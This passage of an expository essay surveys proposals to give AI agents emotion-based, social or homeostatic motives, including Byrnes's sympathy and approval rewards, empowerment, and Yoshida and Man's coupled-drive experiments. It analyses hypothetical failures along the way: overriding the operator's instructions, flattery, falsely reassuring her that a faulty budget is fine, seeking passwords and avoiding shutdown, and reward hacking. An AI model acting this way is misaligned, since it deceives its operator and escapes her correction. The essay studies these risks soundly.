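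Sarma and Hay would use the systems as a prior, the agent's beliefs before it sees any evidence. Suppose an agent sees the operator leave her desk at three every afternoon, and each departure is three times as likely if she is collecting a child as if she isn't. An agent that knew nothing of parental care might give this explanation a 3% chance at first. Treating each afternoon as separate evidence, it would need five of them to become more than 75% sure. An agent that expected mammals to look after their young might start at 30% and pass 75% after two. If an agent acts while it learns, needing fewer examples means it makes fewer mistakes that harm the operator.

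The systems also provide the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found an agent needs. If animals want to stop feeling afraid, an agent that can recognise fear can reject a reversed account in which the operator enjoys dreading the budget.

It is less clear whether the agent should have all of these drives itself. Sarma and Hay want them at the core of its goals, not only in its knowledge of other creatures. Rage and grief are as useful as care in a model of the operator, but they could be dangerous as the agent's own motives. The agent might attack whatever threatens its work or panic when the operator closes the program.

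Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, divide human values differently, into three layers. The first contains the reward systems that all mammals share, perhaps including curiosity. The second contains human elaborations of them, such as storytelling, gift giving and group membership, and the third contains what people have concluded by thinking about their values. The researchers worry that many findings in biology and psychology may not be reproducible, so they began collecting studies for others to repeat. Neither paper reports an agent built on these principles, but Sarma and Hay suggest testing the ideas by applying inverse reinforcement learning to large collections of videos and comparing the goals it infers for humans with those for other mammals.

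### The dispute over innate emotions

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) that the brain constructs emotions in the moment, using concepts learned from other people to make sense of sensations from the body. She denies that emotions such as fear and anger each have an innate circuit. Her main evidence is how much each emotion varies. Researchers have not found a bodily pattern or brain region that is present in every case of fear and only in fear, and a frightened animal may freeze, run or attack.

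Panksepp's reply rested on experiments with animals. In many species, electrical stimulation of particular sites deep in the brain produces behaviour that looks like rage or fear. Animals will work to switch some of this stimulation on and some of it off, which suggests that it feels good or bad to them. Young rats still play after their cortex is removed, so play can't depend on concepts stored there. Barrett's side answers that these experiments identify circuits for actions, such as freezing or biting, and that calling those actions fear or rage assumes the point in dispute.

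In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, treats gagging, laughing and one kind of smiling as innate behaviours. But he warns that ordinary emotion words never match the brainstem's signals exactly, and he suspects that some cultures have no concept of physiological arousal.

The dispute matters less if a designer uses the seven systems only as a rough guide to the operator, because they then need only reflect what people generally do, such as protect their children and avoid threats. A designer who wants to copy the systems into a machine needs the list to be right. If Barrett is correct, copying care would mean reproducing both the bodily signals and the culture that taught people how to interpret them.

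### Learning and steering

Byrnes starts by dividing the brain into two subsystems rather than from a list of emotions. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts in a random state and learns during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuitry that the genes specify in detail. It supplies innate drives, so that eating when hungry is good and pain is bad. On this view, humans and squirrels may have similar learning algorithms but learn to do different things because their steering subsystems reward different things.

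A researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex, welcomes Byrnes's division in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. (A cost function is like a reward function, except that the learner tries to make the number small.)

Byrnes regards the innate drives as roughly equivalent to the reward function of a reinforcement learning agent. Sennesh disputes that the brain has a reward function. In the affective-taxis model, the slope of a landscape of bodily needs guides behaviour, and learning from reward is a later refinement. Byrnes can answer part of this objection, because his rewards already depend on the state of the body. The two still disagree about what the innate signals do. Byrnes thinks these signals train the cortex, so that a person comes to want whatever has led to reward.

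A reinforcement learning agent's code has a place for a reward function, and Byrnes thinks choosing that function is by far the best opportunity designers have to influence a brain-like AI's motivations. But if Sennesh is right, the brain contains no such function to copy, and imitating human motivation would require modeling a body and its changing needs.

### Fixed circuits and learned concepts

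Byrnes's division makes social drives hard to explain. A person forms her concepts during her life, and they carry no labels that her genes could have specified in advance. Yet people react strongly to very specific thoughts. In Byrnes's example, hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute may feel quite different from hearing that Fang does, although the two thoughts consist of much the same kind of data. The applicant's stomach might drop when she reads that a reviewer called her work derivative. Her hypothalamus can't interpret the words, so something must connect the pattern of activity they produce in her cortex to an innate reaction.

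Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. His earlier *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) cites rodent studies in which groups of neurons in the hypothalamus coordinate innate social reactions. These studies make it more plausible that human social drives start there too, but they don't explain how such neurons could respond to a reviewer's report.

Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. They can easily write "reward the agent when the operator is well" in English, but the code that computes the reward has to locate the agent's concept of the operator's well-being. If a learning agent has such a concept, it is a pattern somewhere among its parameters.

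### Reading another person's feelings

The May 2026 revision of Byrnes's paper proposes a four-part solution. The first part is a set of crude detectors in the steering subsystem. One responds to things that scuttle like spiders and often gives false alarms. Others respond to human faces, voices, movements and touch. Any of these human detectors can trigger a brief, involuntary shift of attention that Byrnes calls the social attention reflex.

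The second part is a set of short-term predictors, which learn to anticipate innate reactions. Each predictor receives whatever the cortex is currently representing and learns from the reaction that follows. Its output can also trigger the reaction by itself. After enough frights, someone can feel a jolt just from hearing that a spider is behind her. Similarly, the thought of an absent friend can set off the social attention reflex.

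The third part is a predictor that takes its input from a person's concepts of bodily feeling and learns only while she is paying attention to her body. When the applicant notices her heart pounding, for example, her cortex is using its concept of stress while her steering subsystem is in a state of arousal, so the predictor connects the two. It gradually learns to translate unlabelled concepts into signals that innate circuits can use. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that researchers train to find where an artificial neural network represents a particular idea.

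The fourth part applies the translator to someone else. When a colleague walks in looking tense, the social attention reflex shifts the applicant's attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Her concepts of feeling can then match the colleague's state, so the concept of stress becomes active. The translator converts it into an arousal signal, which passes through a gate that opens only during the reflex. Her steering subsystem thus receives a signal of the colleague's stress, even though her genes contain no description of what a stressed colleague looks like.

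The predictor has to stop learning during the reflex. The applicant may be calm while her colleague is stressed. If the predictor kept learning, the connection between the concept of stress and arousal would weaken, because the two would no longer occur together.

Byrnes doubts that people need innate responses to particular facial expressions, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He thinks a person notices what she feels when she smiles, and later uses the same association in reverse when someone else smiles. The mechanism responds only to what another person seems to feel, and not directly to what they see or think, because the steering subsystem has signals for things like arousal and body temperature but none for objects or ideas, such as a saxophone or a balanced budget.

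Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly comfortable with the translator and the gate, and much less sure of the particular drives he derives from them. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they felt friendly towards. This fits his theory, though he allows that rats might just find a companion's happy squeak rewarding. He can only guess where in the brain the social attention reflex is. He suggests that experimenters look for it by locating the brain's innate face detector and testing the areas it sends signals to.

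### Sympathy and approval

A reading of someone's feelings doesn't by itself make anyone care about them. Byrnes adds two innate quantities, one for how far the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and one for how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. He presents this as a circuit diagram, but a simple version in symbols would be:

reward = stakes × friendship × how pleased the other person seems

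Stakes range from 0 to 1, while friendship and the other person's apparent mood range from −1 to 1. If a neighbour seems upset, with a mood of −0.6, friendship is 0.8 and stakes are 0.5, the applicant's reward is −0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.24, so she has a reason to help. If her head of department has the same mood and friendship values but stakes are 1, the reward is −0.48. For an equally upset rival with friendship of −0.8 and stakes of 0.5, the reward is +0.24, so she enjoys seeing him upset.

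Byrnes calls the friendly version sympathy reward. The same circuit also produces approval reward, the satisfaction of being liked or admired. The circuit is most active when someone makes eye contact with a person, says hello to her or starts a conversation with her. Whoever does this is usually thinking about her at the time, so her brain often rewards her for pleasing people who have her in mind. Byrnes predicts that a person who hardly notices others at the edge of her vision but responds strongly to eye contact would care more about approval than sympathy.

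The drive for approval can work even when no one is watching. A person can feel proud just by imagining how someone she admires, or even a cartoon character, would react to her. Byrnes traces much of people's concern with status, blame and social norms to this drive.

Readers pointed out a weakness of sympathy to Byrnes. If thinking about an unhappy friend is unpleasant, the easiest remedy is to think about something else. Byrnes agrees that people often do this, and gives the example of people who burn out in jobs caring for the traumatised. But people generally can't just decide that the friend is happy, because their picture of the world comes from learning to predict it, whether or not the predictions are pleasant.

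### Putting social drives into an agent

Byrnes has since considered how to give these drives to a hypothetical future AI that learns as the brain does. The AI would need concepts of human emotion that outside code can identify, and would need to use them when it notices or thinks about people. Its reward would then depend on the result. Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech. To identify the emotional concepts, Byrnes leans towards interpretability methods, which examine what a network represents internally. He would also like a complete model of human emotions and moods to guide the work, but says nobody has one.

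The designer can leave out parts of human nature. For example, keeping the friendship term positive would remove spite and the enjoyment of other people's misfortunes. However, the agent would recognise other people's feelings through its own, so leaving out a major emotion might make it worse at noticing that emotion in others. Byrnes suggests that spite might have to remain at a very low level, or exist only during training.

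The detectors also determine whom the agent cares about. If they are too narrow, it may be as indifferent to some people as most people are to bacteria, and if they are too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune them to respond to people and rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals.

An agent driven only by sympathy would want people to feel good, which would give it a reason to put them all on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that a desire for approval would counteract this by leading the agent to take pride in honesty, helpfulness and respect for people's choices. But the same desire could also make the grant agent flatter its operator. Byrnes sees this danger, and expects that an agent that wants one person's approval would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest.

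Byrnes therefore prefers to start with something the agent enjoys for its own sake. His analogy is a man who loves wine, comes to admire people who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur because they would approve. An agent that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in clarity and honesty in the same way. Byrnes is unsure how this process works even in people, and concedes that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose such a convoluted way to make a machine honest.

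### Other proposals for built-in motives

Byrnes reconstructs the brain's rewards mostly by reasoning from published findings. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues discuss recovering the brain's objectives from neural data. Roughly, researchers would look for objectives that, when used to train an artificial system, lead it to reproduce the recorded activity and behaviour. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings as extra evidence, and it would have the same problem of distinguishing a person's values from her mistakes.

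The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a hard-wired source of motivation in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design contains a cost module with two parts. A fixed part measures the agent's immediate discomfort, and a trainable part predicts its future discomfort. The agent plans actions that keep the cost low. Byrnes objects that LeCun doesn't explain what to put in the fixed part to make the agent care about people. The symbol grounding problem makes this gap hard to fill. A designer can easily hard-wire a smile detector, but an agent that only needed to satisfy the detector could show it photographs of smiles.

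Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, brought the idea to a wide audience in August 2025, when he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He said he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

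The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed at the same conference and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own, and named empathy and submission to humans as two things to hard-wire. Byrnes has since written that love for humanity is not a separate engineering problem, because he thinks the brain produces love in much the same way as it produces sympathy and approval.

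### Caring and obeying

LeCun's two requirements, submission and empathy, can conflict. A mother responds to her baby's crying, but she doesn't take instructions from it, and she puts it to bed when it is tired whether or not it wants to go. An agent that treated its operator this way would care about her but give her little control. If submission always overrides empathy, the operator has control, but empathy affects only the cases that her instructions leave open.

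Byrnes similarly distinguishes two kinds of agent. Designers can choose an aim and build an agent to pursue it, or they can give an agent social instincts and let its aims develop from them and its experience. The first kind of agent does what its designers chose if they manage to install the aim, but Byrnes has become more pessimistic about whether they can. An agent with social instincts may turn out to be kind, but nobody has decided in advance what it will want in a particular case.

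Suppose the applicant tells her agent on Thursday to keep reminding her to work until two in the morning. An agent with a strong sympathy drive might notice her distress and stop the reminders at eleven. If it judged well, she sleeps and is grateful, but otherwise she misses a deadline that she had knowingly decided to lose sleep over. She can't correct the agent by repeating the instruction, because it has already decided to disregard it.

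The agent may not take the operator's side against other people either. Suppose it gives everyone the same friendship and stakes in the formula above. If the operator wins the grant, her pleasure adds as much to the reward as a rival's equal disappointment subtracts, so the agent has no reason to prefer her application. A designer could make the agent loyal by setting the stakes at 1 for the operator and 0.2 for everyone else. But the agent would then also be quicker to hand the operator's unfinished sections to the junior co-applicant, because the co-applicant's bad night would count a fifth as much as the operator's.

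Social drives also respond to people's feelings, but the operator's goal isn't a feeling. She may be relieved on Friday whether the application is good or bad. The agent would have to learn that a sound budget leads to a happier operator months later, and care enough about that distant reaction to spend Thursday checking figures.

The difficulty is greater when the operator is an organisation, such as a university grants office, because it has no face, voice or feelings to trigger the social attention reflex. An agent working for the office would respond instead to its staff and to the applicants who contact it. If a distressed applicant asked for an exception to the rules, the agent's sympathy would favour the applicant, because the policy it was supposed to apply has no feelings to sympathise with.

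Of the motives Byrnes has considered for a brain-like AI, he currently prefers a desire to work out what is true and tell people, even when they would rather not hear it. He thinks aiming for an obedient, helpful assistant would be harder and give a worse result. Most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps arguing with them, so an agent that took pride in being helpful would tend to tell them what they wanted to hear. Byrnes has in mind an agent that advises people on the dangers of advanced AI, and he expects even this plan to fail. In the grant example, such an agent would keep telling the applicant that her budget was wrong after she had approved the draft. It would be a valuable reviewer, but she might hesitate to let it decide when to submit the form.

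## Agents with needs of their own, tied to the operator's

Some researchers think that a mother's care for her baby depends on the fact that she can be hungry, tired or hurt herself. They also think that a machine with nothing at stake can't care about anyone, whatever its designer writes into its reward function. They therefore want to give machines needs of their own and tie those needs to people's.

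### Having something at stake

People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals these are. A chess program tries to win because its programmer chose that goal, and it is no worse off if it loses. A living thing has the goal of keeping its body in a condition that allows it to survive, and nobody gave it that goal. On this account, feelings are how a creature with a mind experiences the state of its body, and they help guide its behavior.

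Man and Damasio propose robots that regulate their own condition in a similar way. They draw on soft robotics, which makes machines from flexible materials, and expect the resulting robots to work better in a range of environments. Under certain conditions, such robots might gain a source of motivation and something equivalent to feeling. Man and Damasio also write, in a passage quoted by the entertainment site Nerdist, that robots might behave better just by acting as if they had feelings.

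Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argue that work on artificial empathy focuses on understanding emotions and performing suitable responses but overlooks affect. They think this promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing it requires machines that are themselves vulnerable. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable explains that human sociopaths also learn to respond to other people's emotions in a purely intellectual way, and that this hardly stops them from doing harm. An assistant could likewise tell the grant applicant that her week sounds tiring, then immediately ask her for another section.

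The comparison also shows that vulnerability isn't enough. Human sociopaths have bodies that can be hurt, and Crable notes that they fear consequences for themselves. But they lack a link between their own condition and anyone else's. Damasio recognises this and holds that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

Crable describes one way to link an agent's needs to its operator's, in which the agent would treat certain internal variables as its health. Undesired actions would upset these variables, and good actions would steady them. But a designer would need a rule for which actions were undesired, and that rule would itself be a reward function, with the same gaps as any other short objective.

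A smoke alarm protects a sleeping family without caring about them, but an agent that does complex work may need to care. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan, who worked on the 2023 article, points out that nobody can foresee and guard against every decision such an agent makes. A general motive to avoid harming people might cover the cases that no rule anticipates. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, suggests that artificial agents may never develop morality unless they also aim to preserve themselves.

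### Two conditions of embodiment

*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) defines what it would take for an agent to have something at stake. It restates two ideas from the philosopher Martin Heidegger in reinforcement learning terms.

One condition is being-in-the-world, which means that the agent's sensors, its policy and the parts that carry out its actions belong to the environment, so events there can change them. For example, a care robot's camera might blur as its battery runs low, or a fall might weaken its arm. In most simulations, nothing that happens can damage the agent's ability to see, decide or act.

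The other condition is being-towards-death, which means that the agent drifts towards a terminal state unless it spends energy to stay away. A terminal state is one that the agent can't leave whatever it does. Ordinary training programs restart the simulation when an agent reaches such a state, but here there is no restart. Christov-Moore and colleagues base the drift on the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder in a closed system doesn't decrease.

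On this account, an agent keeps its integrity as long as it can avoid terminal states. Its health is the probability that it will avoid them over a given period, and its vulnerability is how much changes to its sensors, policy or moving parts raise the probability of a terminal state. Suppose the care robot has a 1% chance each day of breaking down beyond repair. Its chance of lasting 30 days is 74%. If a blurred camera raises the daily risk to 5%, that chance falls to 21%, so the robot is highly vulnerable to impaired vision. Valence, on the same account, comes from changes in predicted integrity, so cleaning the lens would register as good for the robot without a separate reward for cleaning.

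### Empowerment

A mortal agent can't foresee all its future needs, but it will meet more of them if it has more ways to influence what happens. Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore expect it to seek control over its future as well as food or electricity. They compare this with Friedrich Nietzsche's will to power and measure it by empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about its later states. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, writes this quantity as

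I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about which state will follow before the agent's action is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Empowerment is the largest difference between the two that the agent can produce by varying how often it takes each action.

Suppose the applicant can submit the form, revise it, ask for an extension or withdraw on Thursday evening, and each action leads to a different situation on Friday. If she is equally likely to take any of them, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S|A) is zero, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the funder ignores requests for extensions, asking for one leads to the same situation as revising. That leaves three distinct outcomes, so her empowerment falls to about 1.58 bits. If a fault makes the funder's website carry out one of the four actions at random, whatever she clicks, the outcomes are as varied as before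 but her empowerment is zero. It is also zero in any terminal state, because every action there has the same result.

The agent's behaviour would depend on whose empowerment it maximised. If it maximised its own, it would look for passwords, permissions and computing time, which might not help the applicant, and it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If it maximised the applicant's, it might find the funder's extension policy, prepare both a long and a short version of the summary, and warn her before any step she couldn't undo. It could do this without knowing which option she preferred, so it wouldn't have to rely on her statements, choices or ratings.

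Vivek Myers and colleagues trained assistants in 2024 to increase a partner's influence over events without inferring the partner's goal. The method scaled up to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The game suits the method because putting ingredients within a cook's reach helps with almost any dish.

A grant application fits less well, because completing it closes off options. Once the applicant has submitted, she can no longer take any of the four actions on Thursday's list. An agent that planned only as far as Friday would therefore discourage her from submitting, even though that is the goal of the week. An agent that planned a year ahead might predict that the money would give her many more choices. Christov-Moore and colleagues make the same point about sleep, which reduces a person's control for a night but preserves it over a lifetime.

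Empowerment also doesn't measure how much each choice matters. If the applicant can set the form in any of 16 typefaces, and the agent counts each as a separate state, that choice alone contributes 4 bits, twice as much as the choice between submitting, revising, waiting and withdrawing. A designer can leave typefaces out of the calculation, but must then judge which outcomes the applicant cares about.

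### From survival to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a vulnerable agent can develop care for others without designers imposing it. The further ahead the agent plans, the more other agents affect which futures it can reach, so it has to understand them, and their welfare starts to affect its own survival. A mortal agent can also extend its influence beyond its death by helping others who will outlive it. An agent that has experienced irreversible loss should also be wary of drastic steps that no one can undo.

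These are reasons to help people only while helping benefits the agent. If the university's computing centre supplies the agent's electricity, the agent's survival depends on the centre, and the applicant's lost sleep does not affect it. Even if the applicant paid the bill herself, the agent would have reason only to keep her solvent, which is a much narrower concern than her health or her research. The argument works better for companions who depend on each other for a long time than for software that serves a different applicant every month.

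Christov-Moore and colleagues cite two results in support. In the first, a simulated agent that maximised the variety of its future actions and states gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move around more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. It did this when its representation of the world included the pet's states. The pet's movements then added to the variety the agent was maximising, so including them had much of the effect that a goal of helping would have had. The second result, which Christov-Moore and colleagues call the most relevant to care, shows even more clearly that the designers linked the agent's interests to another's.

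### Agents that share each other's needs

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) uses three small simulated worlds to test when an agent that regulates its own condition will help another. The first is based on experiments in which a mesh separated two capuchin monkeys and only one could reach food. That monkey let the other have some.

In the simulated version, one agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. If either agent stays Low for ten steps, the run ends for both.

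The Possessor learns by homeostatic reinforcement learning, so its reward is a fall in its drive. The drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. In two of them it could see the Partner's energy level, which they call cognitive empathy. In two, the Partner's drive became part of its own, which they call affective empathy:

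drive = Possessor's drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

They trained each version 20 times, with runs of up to 2,000 steps:

| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Shares the Partner's drive | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food, and runs stayed short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food very often, and runs became long |
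| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the Partner was Low, and runs became long |

Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, its own energy is certain to stay High. Passing the food gives it a 10% chance of dropping to Low, which raises its own expected drive by 0.29. If only its own drive counts, it should eat, even when it sees that the Partner is hungry. With the shared drive, passing the food lowers the expected total by 1.18, while eating leaves it unchanged. Here, any weight above 0.1 on the Partner's drive would make sharing the better immediate choice.

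The failure without sharing was predictable from the rules alone, since eating is always best for a Possessor that regulates only itself. The experiment still bears on the argument from shared vulnerability, because the Partner's starvation ended the run for the Possessor too. But the Possessor's reward depended only on changes in its drive, and the end of a run carried no penalty in itself. Its dependence on the Partner did not produce care until Yoshida and Man made the Partner's need part of the Possessor's own.

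The second world is a row of five positions, with the Partner at the left end and the food at the right. Energy is now a number that falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each portion, and the run ends if either agent's energy moves more than 1 away from its set point of 0. Each agent needs a portion about every 33 steps, and a round trip to feed the Partner takes about ten, so the Possessor has time to feed itself and the Partner. Again, it fed both only when it shared the Partner's drive. When it could not see the Partner's energy, it delivered food indiscriminately, and the Partner's condition varied more.

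In the third world, both agents move around a field, find food and can give it away. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. Random accidents, about one every 1,000 steps across the two agents, immediately reduce the victim's energy to that level. The victim then has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the run ends. With shared drives, the agents learned to rescue each other. In one sequence, an agent collected food and carried it to its immobile partner, which then recovered. However, the agents trained as a single network with pooled experience, so each was in effect a copy of the other.

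### Inferring a partner's need

In these experiments, the computer gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) removed this information and instead had each agent display an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed formula produced from its energy level. The Possessor learned a decoder, a way to work out its own energy level from its own expressions, and then applied it to the Partner's expressions.

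In the row of five positions, the runs lasted for these average numbers of steps:

| How the Possessor used the estimate | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342 | 295 |
| As part of its drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| As both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that began at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the figures in the top row are about what one would expect if the Possessor had left the Partner to starve.

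Surprisingly, the Partner survived much longer than it would have without food even when the decoder was untrained and translated expressions by a random formula. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the food-sharing world and leave the cause to further work. The results also varied so widely that the ranges for the trained and untrained decoders overlapped when the Possessor used the estimate only in its drive. The benefit of training is clear only when the Possessor used the estimate in both ways.

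The method works because both agents turn energy into expressions by the same formula, as members of one species might. An assistant and an applicant don't share such a formula. If an assistant gave shorter answers whenever it ran low on memory, it might conclude that an applicant who always writes short messages was running low on something too. A developer could instead train the decoder on records of people, but that would probably require self-report again.

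### Sharing the applicant's distress

A developer could connect the grant agent to the applicant with the same formula. Let the agent have one need of its own, a supply of computing time, and let it share her distress with a weight of 0.5. Each drive is the square of the deficit. On Thursday she finds that her budget doesn't add up, and her distress rises to 4. The agent compares three responses by their effects that evening:

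| Response | Agent's own deficit | Her distress | Shared drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Correct the budget with her | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Tell her that the budget is fine | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The agent would reassure the operator, and the funder would still receive a faulty budget. This could not happen in Yoshida and Man's worlds, because only food relieved a hungry partner, so the agent could not relieve its partner without helping it. But many things can relieve an operator's distress, and several of them bring her no closer to her goal.

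An agent that planned months ahead might see its operator's disappointment at a later rejection as a reason not to give her false reassurance. But if its work for her ended on Friday, her distress in the spring might never affect it.

The developer could tie the agent's drive to the operator's goal instead of her distress, so that errors in the budget raised the drive directly. Falsely reassuring her would then do nothing to lower it. But someone would have to list the errors and omissions that count, as with any set of target ranges, and sympathy for her would no longer guide the agent. An agent working for a university grants office would need such a list anyway, because an office has no distress to share.

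It is also unclear what the agent's own need contributes. The Possessor had to eat because a starved Possessor can't feed anyone. A software assistant gets its electricity and memory from a data centre, so a need of its own mostly gives it something else to pursue. When both simulated agents are Low, eating lowers the shared drive by 2.94 and passing food lowers it by 1.47, so the Possessor eats first. A grant agent short of computing time on Thursday night would secure its own supply before it opened her draft. If the designer removed the agent's own term from the formula, the agent would regulate only her condition and would no longer have needs of its own. A designer who believes that nothing can really care without needs of its own would have a reason to keep the term.

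### Whether motivation depends on hardware

Kiefer accepts that belief and argues that even the agents in these simulations don't value anything. Kiefer also considers the proposal to copy the brain's reward functions, including homeostatic ones, into a machine, and calls it incomplete because such functions limit what an agent does, but the agent also needs something to motivate it to act.

Kiefer's example is a fire. A person who builds one stacks the wood so that air can flow through it, but doesn't create the energy it releases. Once lit, the fire keeps itself going and spreads where it can. Living bodies are much more complicated, but on Kiefer's account their motivation has a similar source. The body's structure channels spontaneous fluctuations in molecules and cells, which combine into coherent action at larger scales.

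In a digital computer, by contrast, each transistor has to represent a definite value, so engineers suppress the fluctuations that would blur it. Large fluctuations would destroy the simulation. Even a program that makes random choices represents chance in its code and does not draw on physical fluctuations in its hardware. Kiefer concludes that an agent can have desires only if the physical processes in its hardware directly carry out its thinking. Its software would then be lost when that hardware failed, an arrangement known as mortal computation. Ordinary software can be copied without loss and scaled up almost without limit, which Kiefer considers part of why it can't want anything.

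Functionalists hold that a state is a desire or a feeling because of its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of, so a digital system that reproduced the right pattern would have the state too. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, point out that the brain also controls the body through all-or-nothing pulses, although chemical processes continuously adjust them. Functionalists can also ask what physical randomness contributes that computer-generated random numbers could not. If a simulated creature explored, hesitated and recovered exactly as a living one did, the difference in hardware would not help explain its behaviour.

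Kiefer would reply that agency depends on where a change originates, not on behaviour. A person who pours cleaning fluid down a blocked pipe doesn't become corrosive, because the change originates in the fluid. In the same way, a digital agent's actions may originate in its code and power supply, without any agent at the level where people see one. This position is coherent, but it depends on a broad definition of agency as the power to originate change, and a functionalist can reject that definition.

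Kiefer takes simulated agents' tendency to hack their rewards as an observable sign that they lack real motivation, but living creatures do much the same. A cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it registers no mess. People take drugs that produce pleasure without meeting any bodily need, and Solms and colleagues describe addiction as the hijacking of a reward signal. Reward hacking can't show that a machine has no desires if addicts still have them.

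An agent can protect the grant applicant's sleep whether or not it values anything, just as the Possessor could share its food without valuing anything, so the dispute matters less to her than it might seem. Kiefer's argument matters for whether she could trust the agent in situations unlike its training, where real care might be more reliable than an imitation of it. Nobody has yet compared the two in an experiment, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first establishing which machines care.

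### A machine that might suffer

If functionalism is right, an agent with needs might have feelings, including bad ones. Solms and colleagues, based mainly in Cape Town, are developing an agent that they think could plausibly feel. It lives in a simple simulated world and has to satisfy three competing needs to stay "alive". Their September 2026 case study sets out how anyone could tell whether it is conscious.

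Homeostatic reinforcement learning, as Keramati and Gutkin describe it, adds an animal's deficits together into one drive, whereas this design keeps the agent's needs separate and gives priority to one at a time. Solms and colleagues compare this with a lecturer who doesn't notice a full bladder until the lecture is over. They object to adding needs together because eight points out of ten for overheating and eight out of ten for suffocation don't make sixteen out of twenty of a general need. An animal in a burning building that reduced the total by moving away from the flames, while ignoring its air supply, would suffocate. However, their agent still reduces everything to a single score when it selects a course of action.

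The agent has no direct access to its own simulated body. It has to infer from limited readings which need is most pressing, how confident it is of that, and which action is likely to help. Solms and colleagues identify feeling with changes in this confidence. On their account, the agent should feel good when it expects to meet its main need and events bear this out, and bad when its prospects worsen. Because it can be mistaken about its own body, it has a point of view that can differ from the facts.

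Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass a test used in animal research. Zebrafish return to a place where they have received cocaine, although the drug meets no bodily need, and many scientists take this as evidence that the fish feel pleasure. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, specialists in animal and artificial consciousness chose this kind of test as the most compelling. Solms and colleagues expect their agent to keep returning to a location with signals that used to accompany something it needed, until the unmet need became too strong to ignore.

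Solms and colleagues don't regard a pass as proof of feeling, because a machine without feelings could also pass if a faulty sensor reported that the cocaine was nutritious. They therefore base their case on the mechanism, which they think a feeling creature would share. The weakness is that parts of the mechanism are fairly ordinary. A drone's autopilot also estimates its battery level and position from imperfect readings, and decides whether to deal with the wind or the battery first. They can point to the agent's separate needs and its use of confidence in choosing between them, but a sceptic can ask why these additions should turn calculation into experience.

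Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, also thinks that nobody can observe another being's experience directly, but would look for evidence of it in an AI's behaviour. Whether an AI has experiences matters because, as Novelli notes, many moral theories would grant moral standing to one that does. A developer would then need a good reason to make it suffer.

This worry applies to training, because learning by trial and error requires failures, and in an agent like the one Solms and colleagues describe, failing to meet a need is supposed to be distressing. In Yoshida and Man's row of five positions, the Possessor trained for a million steps. If runs lasted about 350 steps because it never learned to share, nearly 3,000 Partners starved in a single training session. These networks are tiny, and Yoshida and Man don't claim that they feel anything.

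In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that developers could cause suffering on an enormous scale before anyone understood how to recognise or prevent it. Solms and colleagues say their account of subjectivity is close to his, but their case study is about how to detect feelings and does not address whether anyone should build a machine that has them.

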